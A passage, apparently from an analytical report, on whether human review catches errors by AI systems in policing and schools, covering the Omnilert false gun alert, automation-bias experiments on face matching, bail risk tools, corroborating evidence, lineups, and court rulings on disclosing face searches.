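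On paper, the school district had a sound system of deferral. Its trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and they call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts for information only. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
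| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes, 11 minutes before the principal reported the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated why the principal did not know about the cancellation. According to The Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

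The officers who responded had not seen the cancellation either. According to the complaint described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran toward the students, several with guns drawn. They made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. The review did work, but it was a mistake to send the alert to people who had no part in the review and could still call the police. Fifteen people received it, ten of them in the police department.

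The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and hold training twice a year. Training alone is a weak safeguard, because a principal would have to remember the procedure while believing that a student has a gun. It would be safer if a cancellation replaced the image on every recipient's phone, and if police dispatchers checked an alert's status before sending officers.

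The students sued on November 17, 2026. They want a court to bar the county from using the software until it adopts adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing them.

Past alerts were also a reason for caution. Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software first flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it then forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. An alert alone, even after the company's staff had checked it, was therefore weak evidence that the police needed to come. Matthews points out that the rest were not all false detections, since some involved replica guns or objects worth a closer look.

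### What to do when no reviewer is free

By default, police should not stop, arrest or detain anyone based on a face match or a record match until a competent reviewer has decided the case. The lead can stay open, marked as unreviewed, and police can still act on other evidence if it is strong enough by itself. If someone is already in custody because of the match, the reviewer should have a short deadline. If the deadline passes without a decision, police should release the person unless other evidence justifies holding them.

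A competent reviewer has training for the task, time to do it, access to evidence besides the two pictures being compared, and the authority to say no. Senior rank is not enough. For example, the sergeant who approved the warrant request for Robert Williams worked in timekeeping.

With the careful reviewer above, the cost rule allows an arrest without review when the probability is at least about 0.98. But police seldom have a calibrated probability, and without a reviewer, nobody can say that a particular match has reached 0.98.

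A gun alert needs a different default because people could die during a delay. In January 2025, a student shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. A student injured in the attack has sued, alleging that the software was running but did not detect the gun before the shooting. If missing a gunman is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly searching a student at gunpoint, the cost rule favors a police response even when the chance of a real gun is 1 percent.

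However, police can respond without pointing guns at the first students they see. If no reviewer is free, the dispatcher should send officers, give them the image and tell them nobody has confirmed the alert. Someone should watch the live camera and keep the officers informed on the way. Unless they see a weapon or another immediate threat, the officers should start by looking and asking questions, and at Kenwood they would have found four teenagers eating chips at a picnic table.

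## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

In the earlier example, whether a review was worthwhile depended on how often the reviewer approved a wrong match. In experiments, untrained people comparing two photographs accept between 8 and 25 percent of wrong matches. They do much worse when they pick from a list, and a label that says "same person" makes them accept more wrong matches.

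### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it in flight simulators. They distinguished errors of omission, when a pilot overlooks a problem because no alarm sounded, from errors of commission, when a pilot acts on a false alarm although the instruments show nothing wrong. Police make an error of commission when they arrest someone on a false match despite an alibi already in the file.

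Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They explained it mainly in terms of attention, since people with several things to do spend less time checking a machine that is usually right.

Trusting a machine can also be reasonable. If software is right 95 percent of the time at a task where the reviewer is right 75 percent of the time, the reviewer should usually defer to it. The bias appears when strong contrary evidence no longer changes the reviewer's mind. Two other patterns can look similar:

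- **Selective adherence** means following advice that fits one's prejudices and ignoring advice that doesn't. An officer might accept matches to young Black men and question the rest.
- **Over-rejection** means overruling a machine more often than its record justifies.

A warning not to trust the software might reduce automation bias, but it would make over-rejection worse and give a prejudiced officer another excuse to choose which outputs to follow.

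### How well people compare faces on their own

Passport offices use face searches to find people who apply under a second name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of how well people review the results of such searches. Software searched over a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight that looked most like each applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight, if any, showed the applicant. The applicant was present in half of the lists.

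| Group | People tested | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The officers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, but length of service made no difference to accuracy. Individual passport staff's accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 percent. The examiners missed the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they picked a wrong person much less often, which matters more for arrests.

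Matching a photograph to a live person is not much easier than matching two photographs. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers accepted 14 percent of photographs that showed somebody other than the person in front of them. Police make the same comparison when they stop someone after a live facial recognition alert.

Software has improved since then and makes fewer false matches, but the ones it still makes may be harder for reviewers to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, showed 801 untrained people false matches from four current commercial products. Each person judged nine image pairs of different people and three of the same person, without seeing the software's result.

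People wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of pairs that would pass only a lax threshold, one that between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers would pass. They wrongly accepted 21 percent of pairs that would pass a threshold 100 times as strict. At the strict threshold, people's error rate differed almost twofold between products, although all four products were about equally accurate on their own. A police force that compares products only on the software's accuracy could therefore buy the one whose mistakes its operators are least able to spot.

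Reviewers' higher acceptance rate for false matches at a strict threshold doesn't justify choosing a lax one, because the strict threshold gives them far fewer false matches to review. In a million comparisons between strangers, a lax threshold that passes one pair in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false matches, while a strict threshold that passes one pair in 100,000 produces about ten. If reviewers accept 8.5 percent of the false matches at the lax threshold and 21 percent at the strict one, about 85 survive review at the lax threshold and about two at the strict one.

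The faces in this test came from only about 2,000 people, photographed in good light. A search of 19 million custody photographs will find closer lookalikes, so untrained reviewers would probably accept more than 21 percent of them as matches, though trained examiners should do better.

Time and tools also help. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave professionals three months to judge 20 very difficult pairs of face images with their usual methods. They measured accuracy as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen same-person pair as more alike than a randomly chosen pair of different people, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

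| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who do faster checks for police leads | 0.87 |
| Super-recognizers, people with a natural talent for faces | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |

Examiners were highly confident that two different people were the same person in only 0.9 percent of cases. But at least one examiner, one reviewer and one super-recognizer scored below the median student, so a job title doesn't guarantee skill.

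Long candidate lists make the reviewer's job harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which Australian government face examiners checked lists of 10, 50 or 100 people. With longer lists, they picked the wrong person more often and the right person less often. The list that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit had 243 faces, and the examiner chose the one the software had ranked ninth.

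### What a displayed answer does to the reviewer

In the experiments so far, people did not see the software's verdict on each pair, but police operators usually know that the software picked the face in front of them. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how such knowledge affects people's judgments. Volunteers judged 12 pairs of faces. Some saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told that the label came from a computer or from another person. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels contained no information.

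| Label on the pair | Accepted when the faces showed different people | Accepted when they showed the same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well in all three conditions, but the label lowered the resemblance they required before saying "same person". The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers had said they distrusted identifications by other people than by computers.

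The change is large enough to affect an arrest. Suppose a match has a probability of 0.75 before the review. An acceptance by someone who saw no label has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.19, or about 3.7, and raises the probability to 0.917. An acceptance by someone who saw "same person" has a likelihood ratio of 2.9 and raises it to 0.896. At a cost ratio of ten to one, police need a probability of at least 0.909 to make an arrest, so only the first acceptance would justify one. The second is weaker evidence because it partly repeats the software's output.

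People probably rely on face recognition software most when the picture is poor. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the software's labels influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces. The software also makes more mistakes with poor pictures.

The form of the software's answer also affects reviewers' judgments. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces with help from software that was right every time. One group saw the software's similarity score, and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the label leaned further toward "match" and were too confident about pairs near the threshold. Those who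 saw the score could tell which answers were close calls. Nobody in either group got every pair right, although they knew that the software was more than 99.9 percent accurate and could have copied its answers.

Only a tenth of those pairs showed different people, which is closer to real identity checks than the half that is usual in such tests. The proportion matters because people overlook rare errors more easily. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which people missed a quarter of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. This is a particular problem for live cameras. If 2,067 of 2,077 alerts are right, as in London in 2024–25, officers get almost no practice at recognizing a wrong one.

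#### Confidence scores and criminal records

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a real surveillance image of a robber and three candidates who resembled him, none of whom was the robber. The details displayed beside each candidate's face were assigned at random. In one task, these were confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, which used different faces, one man had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery happened and one had served in the Coast Guard.

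Participants thought the man with a score of 98 looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to identify him than to identify either of the other two men. Criminal records had a stronger effect. Of the people who identified someone in the second task, 51 percent chose the man with similar past crimes, and 26 percent chose the man who could not have done it because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the date.

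The two tasks also differed in the race of the faces, which were all white in the first and all Black in the second, so the experiment can't show that a criminal record misleads people more than a score does. The participants were also untrained, and most of them failed an attention check. The more worrying result is that 74 percent identified an innocent man in the first task and 57 percent did in the second, even though they could answer "none of them".

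Professionals are also susceptible to this kind of influence. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the lists that a fingerprint search had returned. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was now at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was. In another experiment, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier decisions after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

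### When two judgments are better than one

If people and software make different mistakes, combining their judgments should catch some of those mistakes. Phillips and colleagues averaged each examiner's rating of a pair of face images with the best algorithm's score. The median result was perfect, and better than averaging the ratings of two examiners. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's scores, so the two judgments were independent.

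Averaging doesn't always help. The later study *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) paired 73 people of very different ability with one algorithm, which scored 0.947 on the same kind of scale. A person who scored lower than the algorithm could still improve the result, but only if the gap was no more than about 0.09. When the researchers combined everyone with the algorithm regardless of ability, about a quarter of the pairings did worse than the algorithm alone.

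Adding the software's score to the operator's judgment is unlikely to expose a false match in a police search, because the operator sees only faces that the software has already scored as similar. A second algorithm from another developer might help more, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes.

### What officials do with the machine's advice

The field evidence on police officers is thin. For a 2019 report, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition. Of the 42 alerts the researchers could assess, officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. The officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejected alerts were false, the officers caught only about half of the errors.

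The software is now much more accurate, but officers may not be much better at catching its remaining mistakes. In 2024–25 the cameras wrongly flagged ten people, and officers spoke to six of them. A short conversation settled those six cases after a comparison of faces had failed to.

Civil servants don't always trust a machine more than a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, with 904 participants, they followed negative advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

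The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, their alertness may fade, and a police force can't assume its officers share it.

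#### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of releasing them before trial. The judge received the score and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided without them in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A wider review, Dyevre (2026) in *Man and Machine*, likewise found that pretrial and sentencing tools have had modest effects at most.

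Even if the number of detentions barely changed, the judge's decisions could have improved if different people were detained. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) uses the random assignment of cases to get around this. With enough cases, the two groups should contain about the same number of defendants who would do no harm if released. If the judge releases ten fewer of these defendants in one group, the judge must have detained about ten more of them in that group.

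Their method also lets the two errors have different costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 1,000 cases:

| | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 600 | 590 | 10 more false positives |
| Released and reoffended | 100 | 90 | 10 fewer misses |

The score made no difference if both errors are equally bad, but if a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, the score did harm equal to 90 misses. A study that reported only accuracy would have found no difference between the two groups.

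In the real trial, the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions to impose cash bail. Replacing the judge with the score alone, or with a language model, would have made those decisions less accurate.

Another study of bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, looked at judges who overrode a risk tool's recommendations. It found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to use relevant information that the tool lacked, and they reacted less to recent dramatic events.

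Neither result carries over directly to a face match. A judge who ignores a risk score still has a defendant, a file and years of experience with similar cases. A detective may have no suspect other than the one the software matched, so ignoring the match is harder. But both studies are reason not to assume that a person with the final say will use it well.

### The dispute over human oversight

Many governments respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to review its output. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to do the checking required. Green also found that, as a result, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without making them safer, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

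The US Department of Homeland Security offers an example of the second flaw. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that the department's late 2024 inventory often classed tools as having no significant impact on rights because a person reviews their output. One such tool detects people near the border so that agents can find and detain them. This classification exempted the tool from stricter risk management, including tests of the software, even though the human review had not been tested.

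Critics of human judgment conclude instead from the same weakness that, if algorithms are more accurate than unaided people, letting people overrule them adds errors. In a 2018 study of New York bail cases, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce jailing by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime. Supporters of this view can also cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, and the people in Mueller's experiment who overruled software that was never wrong. Green's side can cite the labels that changed volunteers' answers and the passport officers who did no better than students. The Dane County result fits neither view well, because the judge was hardly swayed by the tool and did better than the tool would have done alone.

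Much of the disagreement disappears once one of the two errors is treated as worse than the other. Suppose software flags 100 people, 90 of them correctly, and a reviewer can reject a match but not add one. Suppose also that the reviewer accepts 21 percent of wrong matches and 67 percent of right ones, as untrained people did at the strict threshold in the 2026 experiment.

| | No reviewer | With the reviewer |
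|---|---|---|
| Innocent people arrested | 10 | 2.1 |
| Right people let go | 0 | 29.7 |
| Decisions that are right | 90% | 68% |
| Total harm if both errors are equally bad | 10 | 31.8 |
| Total harm if a wrongful arrest is as bad as ten misses | 100 | 50.7 |

The reviewer makes the decisions much less accurate but still halves the harm. Evidence that people add errors when they overrule a machine is therefore not enough to justify removing human reviewers, because it matters which errors they add. A reviewer who can only stop an arrest can't cause a wrongful one, but a judge who can overrule a recommendation to release someone can add wrongful detentions.

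Green is still right that a reviewer doesn't make bad software acceptable. If the police in this example switched to software that was right about only 80 of the 100 people, on the grounds that someone checks its matches, twice as many innocent people would be arrested. Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to show that the tool is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works, and let the public review the evidence. For face searches, the agency could show whether the oversight works by measuring how many false matches its own operators accept.

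### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training is the most common remedy for reviewers missing the system's errors, and the weakest on its own. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits for face matching as small and inconsistent. Many users also get no training. The two cite a US government report which found that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed the training, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

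Choosing reviewers who are good at matching faces works better. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognizers were right 76 percent of the time on the passport test with eight candidates, compared with 46 percent for students, but they had no significant advantage over examiners. A police force could give its officers a similar test and assign searches to those who do well. The test should score wrong identifications separately from misses, since an officer who picks somebody from every list could find many culprits while also identifying innocent people.

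**Judging before seeing the output.** If operators record their own view first, their supervisor has a judgment that the system's output did not influence. But operators may still change their minds after seeing the output. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged each pair of faces, saw an answer from a system they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then decided again. Seeing the answer improved their accuracy overall, most of all when they had only two seconds to view the faces. When the system was wrong, however, their accuracy fell, even when they had ten seconds. On average, they remained less accurate than the system alone.

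The first answer should therefore stay on the record, and any change to it should be recorded with a reason, as Stewart and Kukucka recommend. A second reviewer should not know what the first decided. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants who saw the verdict of a fictional super-recognizer tended to follow it, and skill at recognizing faces did not make them less likely to do so.

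The operator who compares the faces doesn't need to know about a candidate's criminal record either. The detective who decides on an arrest needs other facts, such as the candidate's height, tattoos and whereabouts. The operator could judge only the faces, and the detective could check everything else.

**Feedback and planted errors.** Studies cited by White and colleagues found that people get better at matching faces when they learn which of their answers were wrong. Police operators seldom find out. An agency can give them this feedback by adding faces it knows are wrong to candidate lists. Stewart and Kukucka suggest using people who look similar but died before the crime. If an operator picks one, the software can flag the mistake immediately, and nobody is arrested.

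Planting faces that are known not to match would also measure the error rate used in the cost calculation. An operator who rejects 59 of them in a row very probably accepts fewer than 5 percent of such faces. The planted faces make wrong matches more common, so operators have more reason to keep looking for them. They have to be as similar to the probe image as the software's real mistakes, or the test will be too easy. White and colleagues propose planting known matches as well, which would identify operators who protect themselves by rejecting everyone.

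Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer because it is less work. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should act on. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that, according to training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials had to give a written explanation to reject a recommendation but only had to click a button to accept one. The Home Office said that officials reviewed every recommendation.

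When officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, a busy official has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the case. If each explanation takes five minutes, an official who rejects 12 of 60 recommendations in a day spends an hour explaining. Supervisors can also read why officials rejected recommendations, but not why they accepted them.

Requiring officials to write the same explanation whether they agree or disagree with the software would remove the incentive to agree. There is a case for going further with coercive action. If wrongly detaining someone is worse than failing to detain someone who should be detained, an official should have to write more to detain a person than to leave them alone, whichever the software recommends.

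## Independent evidence before an arrest

An operator's comparison of two faces, however careful, can't show where the candidate was when the crime happened. Police need corroborating evidence for that, and it is worth little unless it is independent of the match. Evidence is independent if it is no more likely to point to an innocent person whom the software picked than to any other innocent person.

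A fingerprint on the stolen goods passes this test. If the software picked an innocent man because his face resembles the thief's, his fingerprints are no more likely than anyone else's to match the one on the goods. A witness's opinion that he looks like the thief fails the test, because the resemblance that misled the software can also mislead the witness.

Evidence can be independent even if police looked for it only because of the match. Detectives may request a man's phone records because the software named him, but the phone company created those records without knowing about the match.

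After a match, a new piece of evidence *E* multiplies the odds that the candidate is the culprit by this likelihood ratio:

P(*E* | culprit, matched) / P(*E* | innocent, matched)

The usual mistake in calculating the likelihood ratio is to base the denominator on an ordinary innocent person rather than an innocent lookalike. This makes no difference for a fingerprint, but evidence that depends on appearance is more likely to match a lookalike, so it is weaker than it seems.

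### Why a lineup adds so little

In a photo lineup, a witness sees the suspect's picture among those of several "fillers", people whom police know to be innocent. The fillers usually fit a general description, such as a heavy white man in his fifties. The software's candidate resembles the culprit much more closely, because it selected him from millions of people for that resemblance. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* criticizes the lineup in Robert Dillon's case for making the restaurant manager choose between a lookalike and a set of random fillers.

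Suppose the odds that the candidate is the culprit are 1 to 20 after a search, and a witness picks the culprit from a lineup 60 percent of the time. These figures and those below are invented.

| Why police suspected him | Chance the witness picks him if he is innocent | Factor | Odds after she picks him | Chance he is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reason unrelated to his looks | 6% | 10 | 10 to 20 | One in three |
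| The software chose him as a lookalike | 30% | 2 | 2 to 20 | One in eleven |

The witness may be equally sincere and certain in both rows. If arresting an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to arrest the culprit, police need odds of guilt above 10 to 1 before an arrest. Starting from odds of 1 to 20, they need evidence that multiplies the odds by more than 200, and even the untainted lineup falls far short of that. A second witness who picks the same lookalike raises the odds by less than another factor of 2, because the first witness's choice already suggests that this man is easy to mistake for the culprit.

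Police can improve the lineup by taking the fillers from the software's candidate list, provided they have ruled those people out. If a witness who sees six lookalikes picks the culprit 50 percent of the time and any particular innocent person 8 percent of the time, her choice of the suspect multiplies the odds of guilt by about 6. It also helps if the officer who runs the lineup doesn't know which picture shows the suspect. That prevents hints, but it doesn't make the suspect look less like the culprit.

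### Location records, fingerprints, DNA and alibis

Evidence unrelated to a person's face can be far stronger, but its strength depends on the case. The candidates below again start at odds of 1 to 20.

| Evidence | Chance if he is the culprit | Chance if he is an innocent lookalike | Factor | Chance he is the culprit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone near the shop, home in another city | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 98% |
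| Phone near the shop, home next door | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| His fingerprint is on the broken till | 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 99% |
| His employer's records show him at work | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 0.1% |
| He can't show where he was | 80% | 40% | 2 | 9% |

A record that places a phone at the scene of a theft is a reason to arrest someone whose phone would not normally be there, but not a neighbor, whose phone would be there anyway. Records that place a phone elsewhere are weaker evidence of innocence than they look, since a thief can leave the phone at home or lend it to someone.

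A good alibi almost rules out a candidate, but the lack of one adds little to the case against them, because many innocent people spend the evening alone. Checking an alibi may take only a phone call to an employer, so it is hard to excuse the detectives who never asked about one in several of the known wrongful arrests.

Fingerprints and DNA can establish who touched something, but many crimes leave neither, and lab tests take time. Even a match doesn't always show who committed the crime. A customer's print on a shop door is weak evidence against that customer, and the prints that cleared Jason Killinger in Reno only showed who he was.

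Searching a large fingerprint database produces similar prints from different people, just as a face search produces lookalikes. In 2004 the FBI searched its files for a match to a print connected with the Madrid train bombings and wrongly identified an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, who spent two weeks in custody. Comparing a print from the scene with the prints of one person identified by a face search is safer, because there is only one chance of a coincidental match.

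The likelihood ratios for separate items of evidence can be multiplied only if the items are independent of each other and of the match. Phone records and a payment card used near the shop may both show only that the man lives nearby.

### Why officers ignore "lead only" rules

Most American policies treat a face match only as an investigative lead. *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, Washington Post, 2025) examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy.

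One reason is that the policies, like the one in Dillon's case, seldom define adequate follow-up. Another is that officers who don't comply face few consequences. Breaking a department's internal rule doesn't in itself violate the Constitution, so a wrongly arrested person can't win damages by proving only that the officer broke it. An officer with no other suspect also has a reason to assume the lead is correct.

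The warning can also disappear as a match passes from one office to another. In a murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert in Cleveland, Ohio, a regional police intelligence office searched the database of Clearview AI, a company that collects face pictures from the internet. According to a 2026 court brief by the ACLU and other groups supporting Tolbert, the wording grew stronger at each step:

- Clearview's report showed at least eight candidate photographs, with a warning on every page to treat results as "investigative leads" and verify them independently.
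- The intelligence office's email called Tolbert a "likely match" with "similar facial features".
- The detective's sworn statement to the judge said that police had "received an identification".

Nobody had found any new evidence between the first step and the last.

### Rules that define corroboration

Alabama, Colorado and Washington State forbid police to use a face match as the only basis for probable cause. Police can easily meet this requirement by putting the matched person in a lineup, because a witness's choice then gives them a second basis. Under a stricter Maryland law that took effect in October 2024, a match can support probable cause only together with additional evidence that police obtained independently. The law came too late to help Kimberlee Williams. Even under this law, an officer could still argue that a witness's choice from such a lineup counts as independent evidence.

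In June 2024 Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit, paying him $300,000 and accepting limits on police use of face recognition that a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They may not hold the lineup unless independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

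This is the best of the American rules because it identifies the weak evidence that officers had relied on. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since a lineup held after police find other evidence still contains a lookalike. Police should give that lineup very little weight and ask whether the other evidence is enough on its own.

A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. If lawmakers prohibit only warrants that have no evidence besides a match, detectives can get around the law by adding a lineup.

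### What the Kentucky ruling decides

In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, the Kentucky case mentioned earlier, Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the town of Florence, relied solely on a face match to identify him as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent check. Department policy was to treat such matches only as leads. Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution after prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025.

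On November 6, 2026, Judge Meredith refused to dismiss the suit and denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. The judge saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argues that he broke no clearly established law.

The judge was deciding only whether to dismiss the suit, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Osorio still has to prove them, and Kilmer can raise immunity again once both sides have exchanged evidence. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind other judges. In Killinger's case, a federal judge in Nevada gave the officer immunity even while saying that the arrest lacked corroboration.

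Even if higher courts adopt the Kentucky rule, it may not help people whom a witness has picked from a lineup. Porcha Woodruff spent ten hours in jail after a face search was run and the carjacking victim picked her photograph. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy called her time in jail "troubling for many reasons" and warned that such searches "may be fundamentally unreliable", but dismissed her suit against the officer.

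### Telling the judge about the match

A judge who decides on a warrant hears only from the police. If the application leaves out the face search, the judge can't ask how many candidates it returned or what else supports the identification. Disclosing the search is therefore a separate safeguard, and it can work even when the officer has misjudged the evidence.

Tolbert's case shows how a judge can miss that an identification depends on two separate matches. Police watching street cameras saw a man who they thought resembled the gunman, and they got footage of him from a convenience store. A detective testified that the two men had the same "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. The face search then linked the man in the store to Tolbert. Police therefore needed to be right both that the customer was the gunman and that the customer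 was Tolbert. If each step were 80 percent likely to be right, the chance that both were right would be 64 percent.

The judge who approved a search of Tolbert's home did not know about the face search. The trial court later barred prosecutors from using the evidence from the home. Under the US Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant must show that the officer made a false statement, which can include an omission, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the false part and decides whether the rest would have justified the warrant.

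The trial court relied partly on Clearview's warning that nobody should use its results as evidence in a court filing. That reason is weak because judges routinely grant warrants on information that would be inadmissible at trial, and prosecutors argue that a warrant application isn't that kind of filing. A better reason is the claim that police had "received an identification." The ACLU's brief compares this claim to a Pennsylvania case in which a witness said that a man looked "an awful lot like" the attacker, and a federal court held that it was misleading for an officer to write that the witness had "recognized" him.

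Ohio prosecutors have appealed twice. The ACLU and a national association of defense lawyers supported Tolbert in the first appeal, and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, joined them in the second. To appeal a suppression order, Ohio prosecutors must certify that it has left them no reasonable chance of an effective prosecution. Suppression can therefore let a guilty person escape a murder charge even if the software identified the right person. The detective could have avoided that risk by describing the search honestly and looking for more evidence first.

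Suppression also works only if the defendant finds out about the search. The ACLU's brief cites an earlier Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about face searches. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the search that had led to him. Fan (2025) argues in *Suspecting with Data* that legal commentary focuses too much on whether such searches are constitutional, and that rules of evidence could do more against erroneous arrests, secrecy and the "mystique of machine infallibility".

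Besides the match and the details of the search described earlier, officers should have to report any evidence that points away from the suspect and say whether each piece of supporting evidence depends on the match. The judge who signed the warrant for Dillon knew the 93 percent score but not the evidence in Dillon's favor.

Some judges may overreact when police disclose that they used AI. In November 2026 an Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a drunk-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to draft the report (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). An officer may have personally seen everything described in such a report. A disclosure should therefore explain what the AI did, so that a judge can tell whether it identified the suspect or drafted sentences.

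### European rules on human review

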